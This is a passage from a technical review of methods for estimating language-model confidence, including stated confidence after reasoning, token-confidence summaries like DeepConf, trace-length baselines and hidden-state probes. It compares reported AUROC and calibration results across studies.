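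Podolak and Verma also sampled ten short answers without reasoning and computed the semantic entropy of those answers. Together, the ten samples used about as many tokens as one run with a short trace.

| Questions | Measure | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
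| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

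The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning barely changed accuracy on them but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. The better ranking therefore can't be merely a side effect of better answers. Semantic entropy still had the highest AUROC throughout, but the two measures were applied to different answers, especially in mathematics, where the model got far more questions right after reasoning.

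Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its certainty to report and has to write out the alternatives before it can summarise them. To test this, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the trace and predict the first model's answer. The entropy of GPT-4o-mini's predictions detected wrong answers almost as well as the first model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851.

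This shows that the trace contains much of the relevant information, but the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. Kale also found that, before the answer, probes on open models' hidden states predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Some information about certainty therefore seems to exist before the model explores any alternatives, even if its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

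### Alternatives, hedges and backtracking

Yoon and colleagues examined how confidence changes within a trace and which parts of the reasoning affect it. They cut traces on factual questions after every tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. In reasoning models, calibration and ranking improved steadily on almost every metric, while ordinary models showed no such trend. Because accuracy changed little along the way, this is the best evidence here for reading stated confidence late in a trace instead of early.

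*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science, and found that answers settled on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. Text after that point can still help in judging the answer, even if it no longer changes it. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where the trace was cut, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it rejected him.

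They then edited the traces of one reasoning model and asked the model again for its answer and confidence. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "maybe". In another, it removed alternatives and backtracking and kept only the text that directly supported the final answer.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
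| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

A trace without alternatives or backtracking resembles the one about the Alder Bridge, where everything after the guess supports 1889. With such traces, calibration was about as bad as with no trace. Ranking suffered less, with the edited traces keeping about half of the original traces' AUROC gain on TriviaQA and five-sixths on NonambigQA. So alternatives seem to matter mainly for preventing overconfidence, and even one-sided reasoning helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

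Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking of answers by confidence. On TriviaQA it then stated either 95 or 65 per cent almost every time, and the answers it gave at 95 per cent were usually right. Removing the model's explicit reasoning about its own confidence made little difference, which suggests that reasoning about the question matters more.

Non-reasoning models could benefit too. After seeing three examples of this kind of reasoning, GLM-4-32B improved its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.631 to 0.796. But adding "Wait," to make reasoning models continue after they had finished did not reliably improve calibration. Podolak and Verma used the same method and reported continued gains on factual questions, so it's unclear how much extra length helps. Their lower budgets also cut reasoning short, and a model probably gains more from reaching its natural stopping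 point than from continuing past it.

### A score at the end or a marker on the way

A model can also learn to signal doubt while it reasons. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on factual questions to train one version of a model to state its confidence at the end and another to write a special marker, "uncertain", whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable.

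For a stated confidence p, the first version received a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²,

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. At that point the reward is q², so it also gains by answering more accurately.

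The second version received 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is 3.5q with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2 without it. Writing the marker therefore gives the higher expected score when q is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent, provided that writing it doesn't change the answer.

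In the main evaluation, training for confidence at the end reduced ECE from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5 to 3.2 per cent. Asking the untrained model for P(True) instead reduced that share to 39.7 per cent but left ECE at 0.340. The trained score works well for deciding whether to trust an answer, but it can't show which step went wrong.

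The marker can, at least in principle, because it appears at the doubtful step. The model's first markers were spread throughout its responses. With a probe selecting which markers should trigger a document search, the system flagged 88 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 15 per cent before training. Accuracy also rose from 18 to 29 per cent across six data sets. Some of that gain may reflect better formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59 to almost 100 per cent.

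Guo and colleagues then used both signals to decide when to look up documents. On 2,500 questions, the version that used confidence at the end got 41.6 per cent right and searched on 48 per cent of questions. The version that used the marker got 40.9 per cent right and searched on 61 per cent. Without search, the original model got 25.9 per cent right. These results slightly favour confidence at the end, but every system finished a first answer before searching and then answered again. The experiment therefore did not test the marker's main advantage, which is that a system could step in before the model reaches a wrong answer.

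The two kinds of training also changed the model differently. Guo and colleagues compared next-token distributions before and after training using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Confidence training changed little except the distribution over the confidence digit, whereas marker training also changed the distributions for tokens around the marker. They also compared hidden states at these positions using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry. It stayed close to 1 at every layer after confidence training but fell in the later layers after marker training.

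They infer that the model already had a rough internal estimate of its confidence, which training taught it to report, while the marker required new internal states. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, because writing a better number in a fixed place requires less new behaviour than deciding at every step whether to produce the marker.

### Learning to state confidence can lead to self-checking

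Training a model to state its confidence after answering can change its earlier reasoning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each GSM8K training question and used the share of correct answers as the target confidence. They then fine-tuned two small models to state that number after answering. The training loss covered only the confidence statement, and the training included no examples of checking and no reward for correct answers.

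Even so, about 20 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses now contained a self-check, up from under 1.5 per cent, and these tended to be the responses with low stated confidence. On GSM8K, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and its accuracy from 68.7 to 71.3 per cent. On the harder MATH-500, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 41.2 to 56.6 per cent.

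The stated confidence can't have prompted the checks, because the model writes it last. Presumably the training altered weights that the model also uses for reasoning. Training added 62 tokens to the average GSM8K response, but about 49 of them disappeared when the confidence labels were random, so most of the extra reasoning depended on accurate labels. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

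One of Jang and colleagues' results seems to count against late measurement. Their trained model's confidence was about equally well calibrated before and after it reasoned. They take this as evidence that the model draws on internal uncertainty and doesn't need the trace. The training target may explain the result more simply. Right and wrong runs on the same question had the same target, so training didn't reward the model for detecting whether a particular run had gone wrong. Finlay and colleagues set a separate target for each run for this reason.

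### When answer probabilities saturate

The case for late measurement is weakest for answer-token likelihood. Welch and colleagues found that once the context contains an answer and the reasoning for it, that answer's probability can approach 1 without any gain in accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem across up to 20 models and 685,000 responses. Many instruction-tuned models gave nearly all their probability to one option on almost every question, as did the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 explored several options in their traces and kept their probabilities more spread out. P(True) often showed the same concentration, since it is also a token probability.

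Rescaling can't always repair this. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human feedback by dividing its logits by 2.5, which evens out the probabilities. Müller and colleagues argue that rescaling can't fix collapsed scores, which no longer contain information about which answers are right.

Verbal confidence doesn't have to saturate for the same reason, because the confidence number isn't part of the answer. Even when a trace makes the model almost certain to answer 1889, the model can still report only 40 per cent confidence. The results from gpt-oss suggest that the two measures can diverge in practice. Its answer probabilities collapsed, but its stated confidence tracked accuracy on hard questions better than that of most other models.

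Most models don't make good use of this freedom without reasoning or special training. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models kept repeating a few high numbers, which had no visible relation to accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models without reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Answer-token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. For a reliable late measurement, token probabilities are therefore preferable when a model answers at once, and stated confidence is preferable when it has reasoned at length. However, Kumaran argues that stated confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

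## Reading token confidence across the whole trace

The first mention and the final answer are only two points in a trace that may be thousands of tokens long. Some researchers argue that no single point is enough, because how uncertainty changes along the trace helps show whether the answer is right. A model that worked out each step with confidence and a model that guessed early could both give the final answer a probability of 0.97. Any difference between their token probabilities would then have to appear before the answer.

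Some researchers have developed this idea by summarising the token scores of a whole trace in one or a few numbers. Others correct each score for uncertainty earlier in the trace, so that a confident sentence based on a guess no longer looks certain.

### Averages, low points and endings

DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, judges a trace by its weakest stretch or its last one. It starts from a score called token confidence,

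C = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v), where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens at that position.

C is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the other k − 1 tokens then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. In the bridge example, with k = 4, C is 1.51 just before the first mention, when the four years have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The minimum is 1.39, when all four years are equally likely. At the final answer, with 0.97 for 1889 and 0.01 for each of the others, C is 3.46. Like Gabriel and Wang's entropy score, C does not depend on which year the model then writes.

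The simplest summary is the average of C over all the tokens in the trace. Fu and colleagues object that this hides local collapses. If 200 tokens in a trace of 20,000 have half the usual confidence, the average falls by only 0.5 per cent, even though the solution may have gone wrong there. They therefore compute averages over a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens and use either the lowest of these averages or the mean of the lowest tenth. They also use a third score, tail confidence, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, because reasoning often deteriorates towards the end of a long trace.

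These scores can disagree. Suppose two traces answer the bridge question, and each has five parts with the following average token probabilities (which are easier to read than C):

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Trace B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

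Trace A guesses 1889 at once and repeats it. Trace B compares several years before choosing 1894. The average and the tail rank A higher. The lowest part ranks B higher, which is correct in this case. But the numbers for trace A could also come from a model that was unsure of 13 × 745 at first and then multiplied it out, and no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases. In the multiplication case, the lowest part would penalise a correct answer for a doubt the model had resolved.

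To test their scores, Fu and colleagues drew 512 traces for each problem from a pool of 4,096, kept the most confident 10 or 90 per cent, and weighted each remaining trace's vote on the answer by its confidence. The table shows percentage accuracy on two mathematics competitions.

| Model | Competition | Majority vote | Weighted by average | Lowest tenth, 10% kept | Tail, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
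| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

Across the 14 combinations of model and data set, tail confidence with the strict filter beat majority voting 11 times and lost 3. Using the lowest tenth beat it 7 times and lost 5. The traces in each vote answer the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the gains.

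The case against the plain average is weaker than it looks in the table. Weighting by the average changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but it kept every trace, while the methods using the two local scores discarded 90 per cent of them. When only 10 per cent were discarded, the local scores usually made little difference too. The filter may therefore account for much of the gain, and the main results don't show how the average performs with the same filter. The data sets are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Fu and colleagues repeated the vote 64 times, but this adds no new problems.

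The DeepConf paper attributes the losses to traces that are confident and wrong, which it calls a key limitation. DeepConf is more clearly useful for saving computation. A version that stops generating a trace once its confidence drops too low used up to 84.7 per cent fewer tokens than majority voting, with about the same accuracy or better in most settings.

### The shape of the curve

The scores in DeepConf ignore most of the order in which confidence rises and falls. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treated uncertainty as a time series instead. They computed three measures at every token:

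- Distributional uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token distribution.
- Committal uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target token. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. For 1889 it is 0.24 at the first mention and 0.03 at the final answer.
- Epistemic uncertainty is an estimate of how much p would change if the model's weights were slightly different. The researchers compute it from the gradient of p with respect to the weights, and they interpret a high value as a sign that the training data give the prediction little support.

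Each measure has two versions, one for the next token and one for the model's final answer. Researchers can compute the second only after the trace has ended, because it uses the final answer as its target.

This gives six curves for each trace. Grünefeld and colleagues described each curve by five numbers: its means over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits (r²). They trained a logistic regression on these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two data sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ProntoQA (small logic puzzles). The table compares the AUROC of these profiles with that of Self-Certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform and averages this over the trace.

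| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles had a large advantage on GSM8K for the first three models, which aren't designed to produce long reasoning traces. For Qwen 3, a reasoning model, they did no better than the average. Some of the advantage must also come from training, because the regression learned from labelled traces, while Self-Certainty uses no labels. On ProntoQA, the profiles were close to chance for two models. Grünefeld and colleagues note that GSM8K is older and probably appeared in the models' training data, so ProntoQA may be the better test of unfamiliar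 problems.

Uncertainty about the next token was more informative than uncertainty about the eventual answer. On GSM8K, classifiers that used only the next-token curves had higher AUROCs for every model (0.722 to 0.787) than those that used only the answer curves (0.642 to 0.755). This is surprising because the classifier has to judge the answer. Implicit answer conditioning may partly explain the result.

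In wrong traces, uncertainty about the next token was generally higher throughout and fell less. The paper's abstract and detailed results support this, although its discussion section says that a steeper slope indicates a wrong answer. Epistemic uncertainty about the eventual answer, however, was lower in wrong traces. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the model takes poorly supported steps towards an answer that resembles its training data. That would explain the pattern, but the interpretation depends on an approximation they can't verify directly.

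The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801. This suggests that much of the useful information comes early. But school problems often need only a few hundred tokens, so 300 may cover most of a trace from the models that don't reason at length.

In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) used a neural network to find the useful features. The network, NeuralConf, receives only the sequence of DeepConf's token confidences, without the question, the text or the hidden states. They sampled 128 traces per question from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, using 1,200 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. All the traces for a question went into the same split, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising questions from its training data.

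At every input length, from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048, NeuralConf was better than tail confidence at ranking correct traces above incorrect ones. The pattern of confidence across those tokens therefore contains information that the average loses. NeuralConf also generally did better with the end of a trace than with an equally long piece from the beginning. This favours measuring uncertainty late, but the final 2,048 tokens include hesitation and checking as well as the answer.

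Better ranking had little effect on the final vote. Accuracy rose over majority voting from 93.3 to 94.1 per cent on GSM8K, from 94.7 to 94.9 on MATH and from 81.7 to 82.4 on MMLU. With 300 questions in each test set, these are gains of about two, one and two questions. DeepConf's strict filter with tail confidence lowered accuracy on MMLU to 74.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, because 10 per cent of 128 traces leaves about 13 votes, whereas Fu and colleagues had 51.

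### Carrying doubt forward

All these summaries use unadjusted token scores, including the inflated ones that follow a guess. Focus, the attention-based score that did best on HalluEntity, was an early attempt to correct this. Tianhang Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2023. It penalizes a token for uncertainty in earlier tokens, with the penalty set by the strongest attention weight between the token and each earlier one.

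Vazhentsev and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a good rule for this by hand, so they trained their regression, TAD, to learn one. TAD estimates the missing term of the total-probability formula, P(B | not A), where A is a right previous step and B a right current one. They call this estimate G. During training the researchers have a reference answer, so they can put estimates of P(A) and P(B) into the formula and solve for G:

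G = (P(B) − P(B | A) P(A)) / (1 − P(A)).

They tried two sets of estimates. In the first, a token counts as right (1) if it occurs anywhere in the reference answer and as wrong (0) otherwise. This is crude because even "the" can count as right, and the formula is undefined after a right token because its denominator is zero. The second set also uses a similarity score s between the whole answer and the reference. Tokens that occur in the reference get (1 + s)/2, and the others get s. With s = 0.6, these values are 0.8 and 0.6. If a token that occurs in the reference follows one that doesn't, and the model gave the later token a probability of 0.95, then G = (0.8 − 0.95 × 0.6)/0.4 = 0.575.

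When the model answers a new question, TAD predicts G from the two tokens' probabilities and the attention between them in every layer and head. It then uses the full formula to compute the token's corrected confidence, which becomes P(A) for the next token. In the 2024 experiments, TAD helped most with summaries and long answers. On short answers, the plain probability of the sequence was often as good or better, which would make sense if TAD's advantage comes from correcting for earlier text.

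The version that Vazhentsev and colleagues published in 2025 predicts a corrected confidence directly, rather than solving for G as the earlier version did. Its inputs are the attention to up to ten earlier tokens, the probabilities of those tokens and TAD's own earlier scores. Those scores don't exist at the start of training, so the researchers train the regression once without them and then again with the first regression's scores as inputs. Every token in an answer now has the same target, the quality of the whole answer, so a true statement in a bad answer gets a low target. This version is better suited to rejecting answers than to finding the false claims in them.

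TAD does that job well when it has training data for the task. On Llama-3.1 8b, its mean PRR across summarisation, translation and question answering was 0.545, compared with 0.336 for sequence probability and 0.510 for the best of the other trained methods. Focus scored 0.305, so its handwritten penalty did not improve on sequence probability. TAD added about 5 per cent to running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added more than 400 per cent.

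Only a small part of this lead seems to come from carrying doubt forward. A version that predicted the quality of the whole answer without scoring tokens in sequence had a mean PRR only 0.027 lower. The attention weights may instead help TAD to recognise false tokens directly. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that a few attention heads normally attend strongly to the preceding token, but attend to it much less when the model writes a false token. The difference almost disappeared for tokens more than two positions back. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw the same drop in attention when a model called the Sahara the world's largest desert (Antarctica is larger). A signal with such a short range can't show that a guessed year is wrong when the model is already hundreds of tokens past it.

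Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, pass confidence between whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. To leave out filler, they score the connection between each token in one step and each token in the next, and keep only the strong connections. The average probability of the connected tokens gives the current step a confidence q. The running confidence p is then

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁,

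where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the current step. The last value of p is the confidence in the answer.

They tested this on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam (GAOKAO) and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. One of the methods they compared it with was an attention chain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this method follows attention weights back from the answer to find the tokens that matter. The table gives ECE in per cent, where lower is better.

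| Model and data set | Final answer only | Average over trace | Attention chain | Recurrent chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GAOKAO | 18.95 | 14.04 | 10.07 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, CLadder | 21.21 | 12.57 | 6.36 | 5.13 |
| Gemma3-12B, GAOKAO | 18.84 | 14.25 | 13.35 | 5.07 |
| Gemma3-12B, CLadder | 20.20 | 11.31 | 10.10 | 11.00 |

Calibration was much better than with the final answer alone, and usually better than with the attention chain. But Mao and Venkat report no AUROC, and ECE doesn't measure ranking. Their other metric, average negative log-likelihood, also reflects ranking. By that metric, the recurrent chain was slightly better than the plain average for Qwen3-8B on CLadder (0.549 against 0.552) and slightly worse for Gemma3-12B (0.530 against 0.494).

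The formula also reduces the weight of early steps, whether or not the model has resolved the doubt in them. After n steps, the first step has a weight of only (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹. If the five parts of traces A and B are treated as steps, δ = 0.4 gives A a final confidence of 0.87 and B 0.80, so the repeated guess still scores higher. With δ = 0.2 the values are 0.72 and 0.77, and B scores higher. Mao and Venkat found the best settings mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, so both values are reasonable. In a trace of 50 steps, even δ = 0.2 leaves the first step with a weight of about 0.00002.

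With a hidden Markov model, low confidence at an early step can influence the estimates further along the trace. In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues assume that each step is either right or wrong, that the observed confidence scores are noisy evidence of which it is, and that a step's chance of being right depends on whether the previous step was. The forward-backward algorithm then computes the probability that each step is right, given the scores before and after it. A single early error lowers this probability for every later step, an effect the researchers call sequential contamination.

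The effect of the later scores depends on the probabilities the model assigns to them after right and wrong guesses. Suppose a guess has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and a wrong guess stays wrong. If high confidence follows 90 per cent of right guesses and 60 per cent of wrong ones, each later high score multiplies the odds that the guess was right by 1.5. Four such scores raise the probability from 40 to 77 per cent. A standard hidden Markov model counts them as separate evidence, although in the bridge trace they are repetitions of one guess. If high confidence is equally common after right and wrong guesses, the probability correctly stays at 40 per cent.

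On MATH and GSM8K, Saravanakumar and colleagues reduced ECE by 76 per cent compared with the best simple rule. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when they used the probabilities to decide when the model should reconsider a step. That procedure used twice as many tokens, and the extra tokens might have improved accuracy even if the steps had been chosen less carefully.

### Trace length as a rival explanation

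A score for the whole trace may partly measure how long the trace is. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one across its four benchmarks, though the two distributions overlapped considerably. Length is also a useful score by itself. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) ranked answers by trace length, treating the shortest as the most confident. For each reasoning model, the AUROC of this ranking was within about 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over ten data sets and three prompts.

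The two signals were only loosely correlated. When Devic and colleagues put them on the same scale and added them, the sum did better than either alone in 110 of 120 cases with 32-billion-parameter models. Length remained informative after they controlled for problem difficulty and for the known tendency of GRPO, a training method, to change trace length. They think length works largely because longer traces contain more "forking tokens", such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's entropy is usually high. Simply counting the most uncertain of these tokens gave a good ranking.

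They also conclude that length becomes informative only after training for reasoning, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, with a mean of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which was not trained for reasoning, had the highest value. According to this paper, length is informative when a task produces traces of very different lengths, and many of the multiple-choice questions Devic and colleagues used don't produce them.

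Given these figures, any method that uses the whole trace needs to be compared with length as a baseline. Grünefeld et al. and Liu et al. compare their scores with other confidence measures but not with length. The slope of an uncertainty profile is especially likely to be confounded by length. If uncertainty falls by the same total amount in a short trace and a long one, the slope per token is shallower in the long one. Since wrong traces tend to be longer, their slopes could be shallower even if uncertainty fell by as much as it did in correct traces.

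Correcting a score for length can also be a mistake. If a model writes more because it is unsure, the correction removes some of the signal. *U-Space* therefore kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Two scores moved in opposite directions, which the paper attributes to how each one combines token values. With simple scores, for example, adding confident filler lowers the average token uncertainty but can't lower the sum.

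### Routine tokens and separate steps

Most tokens in a trace complete a word, follow grammar or copy something from the question. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by averaging only the probabilities of the least probable 10 per cent of tokens. Using the average log-probability of the full trace instead gave almost the same ranking of the paper's nine models, with a rank correlation of 0.983. Ranking models is an easier test than ranking traces, because differences between single traces can cancel out.

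Measuring only the most uncertain tokens also has problems. Grünefeld and colleagues compared two traces in which Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one die result was than another. The model correctly calculated the probabilities as 50 and 25 per cent in both. In one trace it wrongly reported the ratio, 200 per cent, instead of the difference, 25 per cent. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding level when it chose the ratio, but uncertainty also peaked in the correct trace when it chose the difference. These peaks showed where the model chose an interpretation, but not whether it chose the right one. The largest peaks in both traces were at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, and the researchers think formatting caused them. A score based on the single least confident token could easily pick one of those.

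The text around a doubt can help to interpret it. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a ratio that compares expressions of doubt in a trace with explicit checks, so that a doubt counts for less if the model then verifies the claim. This addresses the problem with traces A and B, but only if the check is real, unlike the remark about the railway station.

Scoring each claim separately shows where in the answer the model is uncertain. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, had models write their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, each with its own confidence. In their example, a model is asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. It correctly answers Kurosawa with a confidence of 0.8, but gives the year of his first award as 1980 instead of 1951. The wrong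 triplet has a confidence of only 0.3, which the score for the whole answer does not show.

On 1,000 Japanese questions that each needed two or three facts, these scores detected right answers backed by wrong evidence, with an AUROC of up to 0.84. The most consistent way to score a triplet was to sample ten responses and count how many contained it. Stated confidence did poorly in the smallest model, Phi-4. The method works because the questions break down neatly into facts. To use it on a long mathematical trace, someone would first have to divide the trace into claims.

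### Transfer to other tasks and models

Methods that learn from labelled traces may learn features specific to one task. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained TAD on other question-answering data sets, its mean PRR across five test sets fell from 0.559 to 0.434. Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.419, and it beat TAD on GSM8K and MMLU. The other trained methods transferred even worse than TAD. All the trained methods, including TAD, did much worse than sequence probability when the researchers trained them on question answering and tested them on summaries and translations.

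Trace length has a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 outside its original domain, a larger drop than for any other signal the paper measured. A length that is unusual for a school problem may be normal for a competition problem.

The curve shape that marks a wrong trace may differ between models. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and data set, and the features of a wrong trace changed from one model to another. Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in right traces from Llama 3.1, but in wrong traces from the reasoning models. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1 would therefore count a straighter line in Qwen 3 as a sign of a right trace, when it is a sign of a wrong one. Liu and colleagues also found a difference by model size. On ReClor, a multiple-choice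 test with plausible wrong options, their network was only modestly better than chance on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much better on those from a 7-billion-parameter one.

Even within one model, high token confidence can be a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, including when most of the answers are correct. Pathak and colleagues had another language model grade the reasoning in each trace out of 100. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average grade rose from 85.7 in the more confident half of traces to 88.5 in the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, although 79.3 per cent of the answers in the most confident tenth were right. Many of the traces in that tenth contained a short solution surrounded by degenerate text.

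## Probing hidden states and trial answers along the way

Kale's results suggest that hidden states may hold information about correctness that doesn't show in a model's output. To extract it with a probe, researchers must choose which token's hidden state to use.

Token probabilities can lose this information because they describe only the next token. After "opened in 1889" in the bridge trace, the next token is almost certainly a full stop, so the output distribution there is about punctuation. The hidden state at "1889" may still reflect how well the year fits what the model learned in training.

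### The exact answer tokens

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for the best token to probe. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from ten data sets, let them answer freely, and trained linear probes at different layers and positions to predict whether each answer was right. They were especially interested in the exact answer tokens, which are the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were modified. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" qualifies. They used another language model to locate these tokens.

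The probes detected errors well right after the question, less well as the answer went on, and best at the exact answer tokens. Performance rose again at the end of the answer but stayed below that peak. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models. The first two columns use the score of the lowest-confidence token, which needs no training.

| Model and data set | Lowest token score, whole answer | Lowest token score, exact answer | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
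|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b, TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b, Math | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3-8b, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3-8b, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3-8b, Math | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.18. The choice of token can matter more than access to hidden states. For Llama on Math, the plain token score at the exact answer had a higher AUROC (0.89) than the probe at the last token (0.82).

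The probe worked best at the last exact answer token, and worse at the answer's first token and the token just before the answer. Token probability is most informative before the model has chosen among the alternatives, but a probe seems to work better once the answer is complete, presumably because it can then assess the answer the model chose.

Probes trained on one data set usually did better than chance on the others, but they rarely did better than simply using the lowest token score in the exact answer. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

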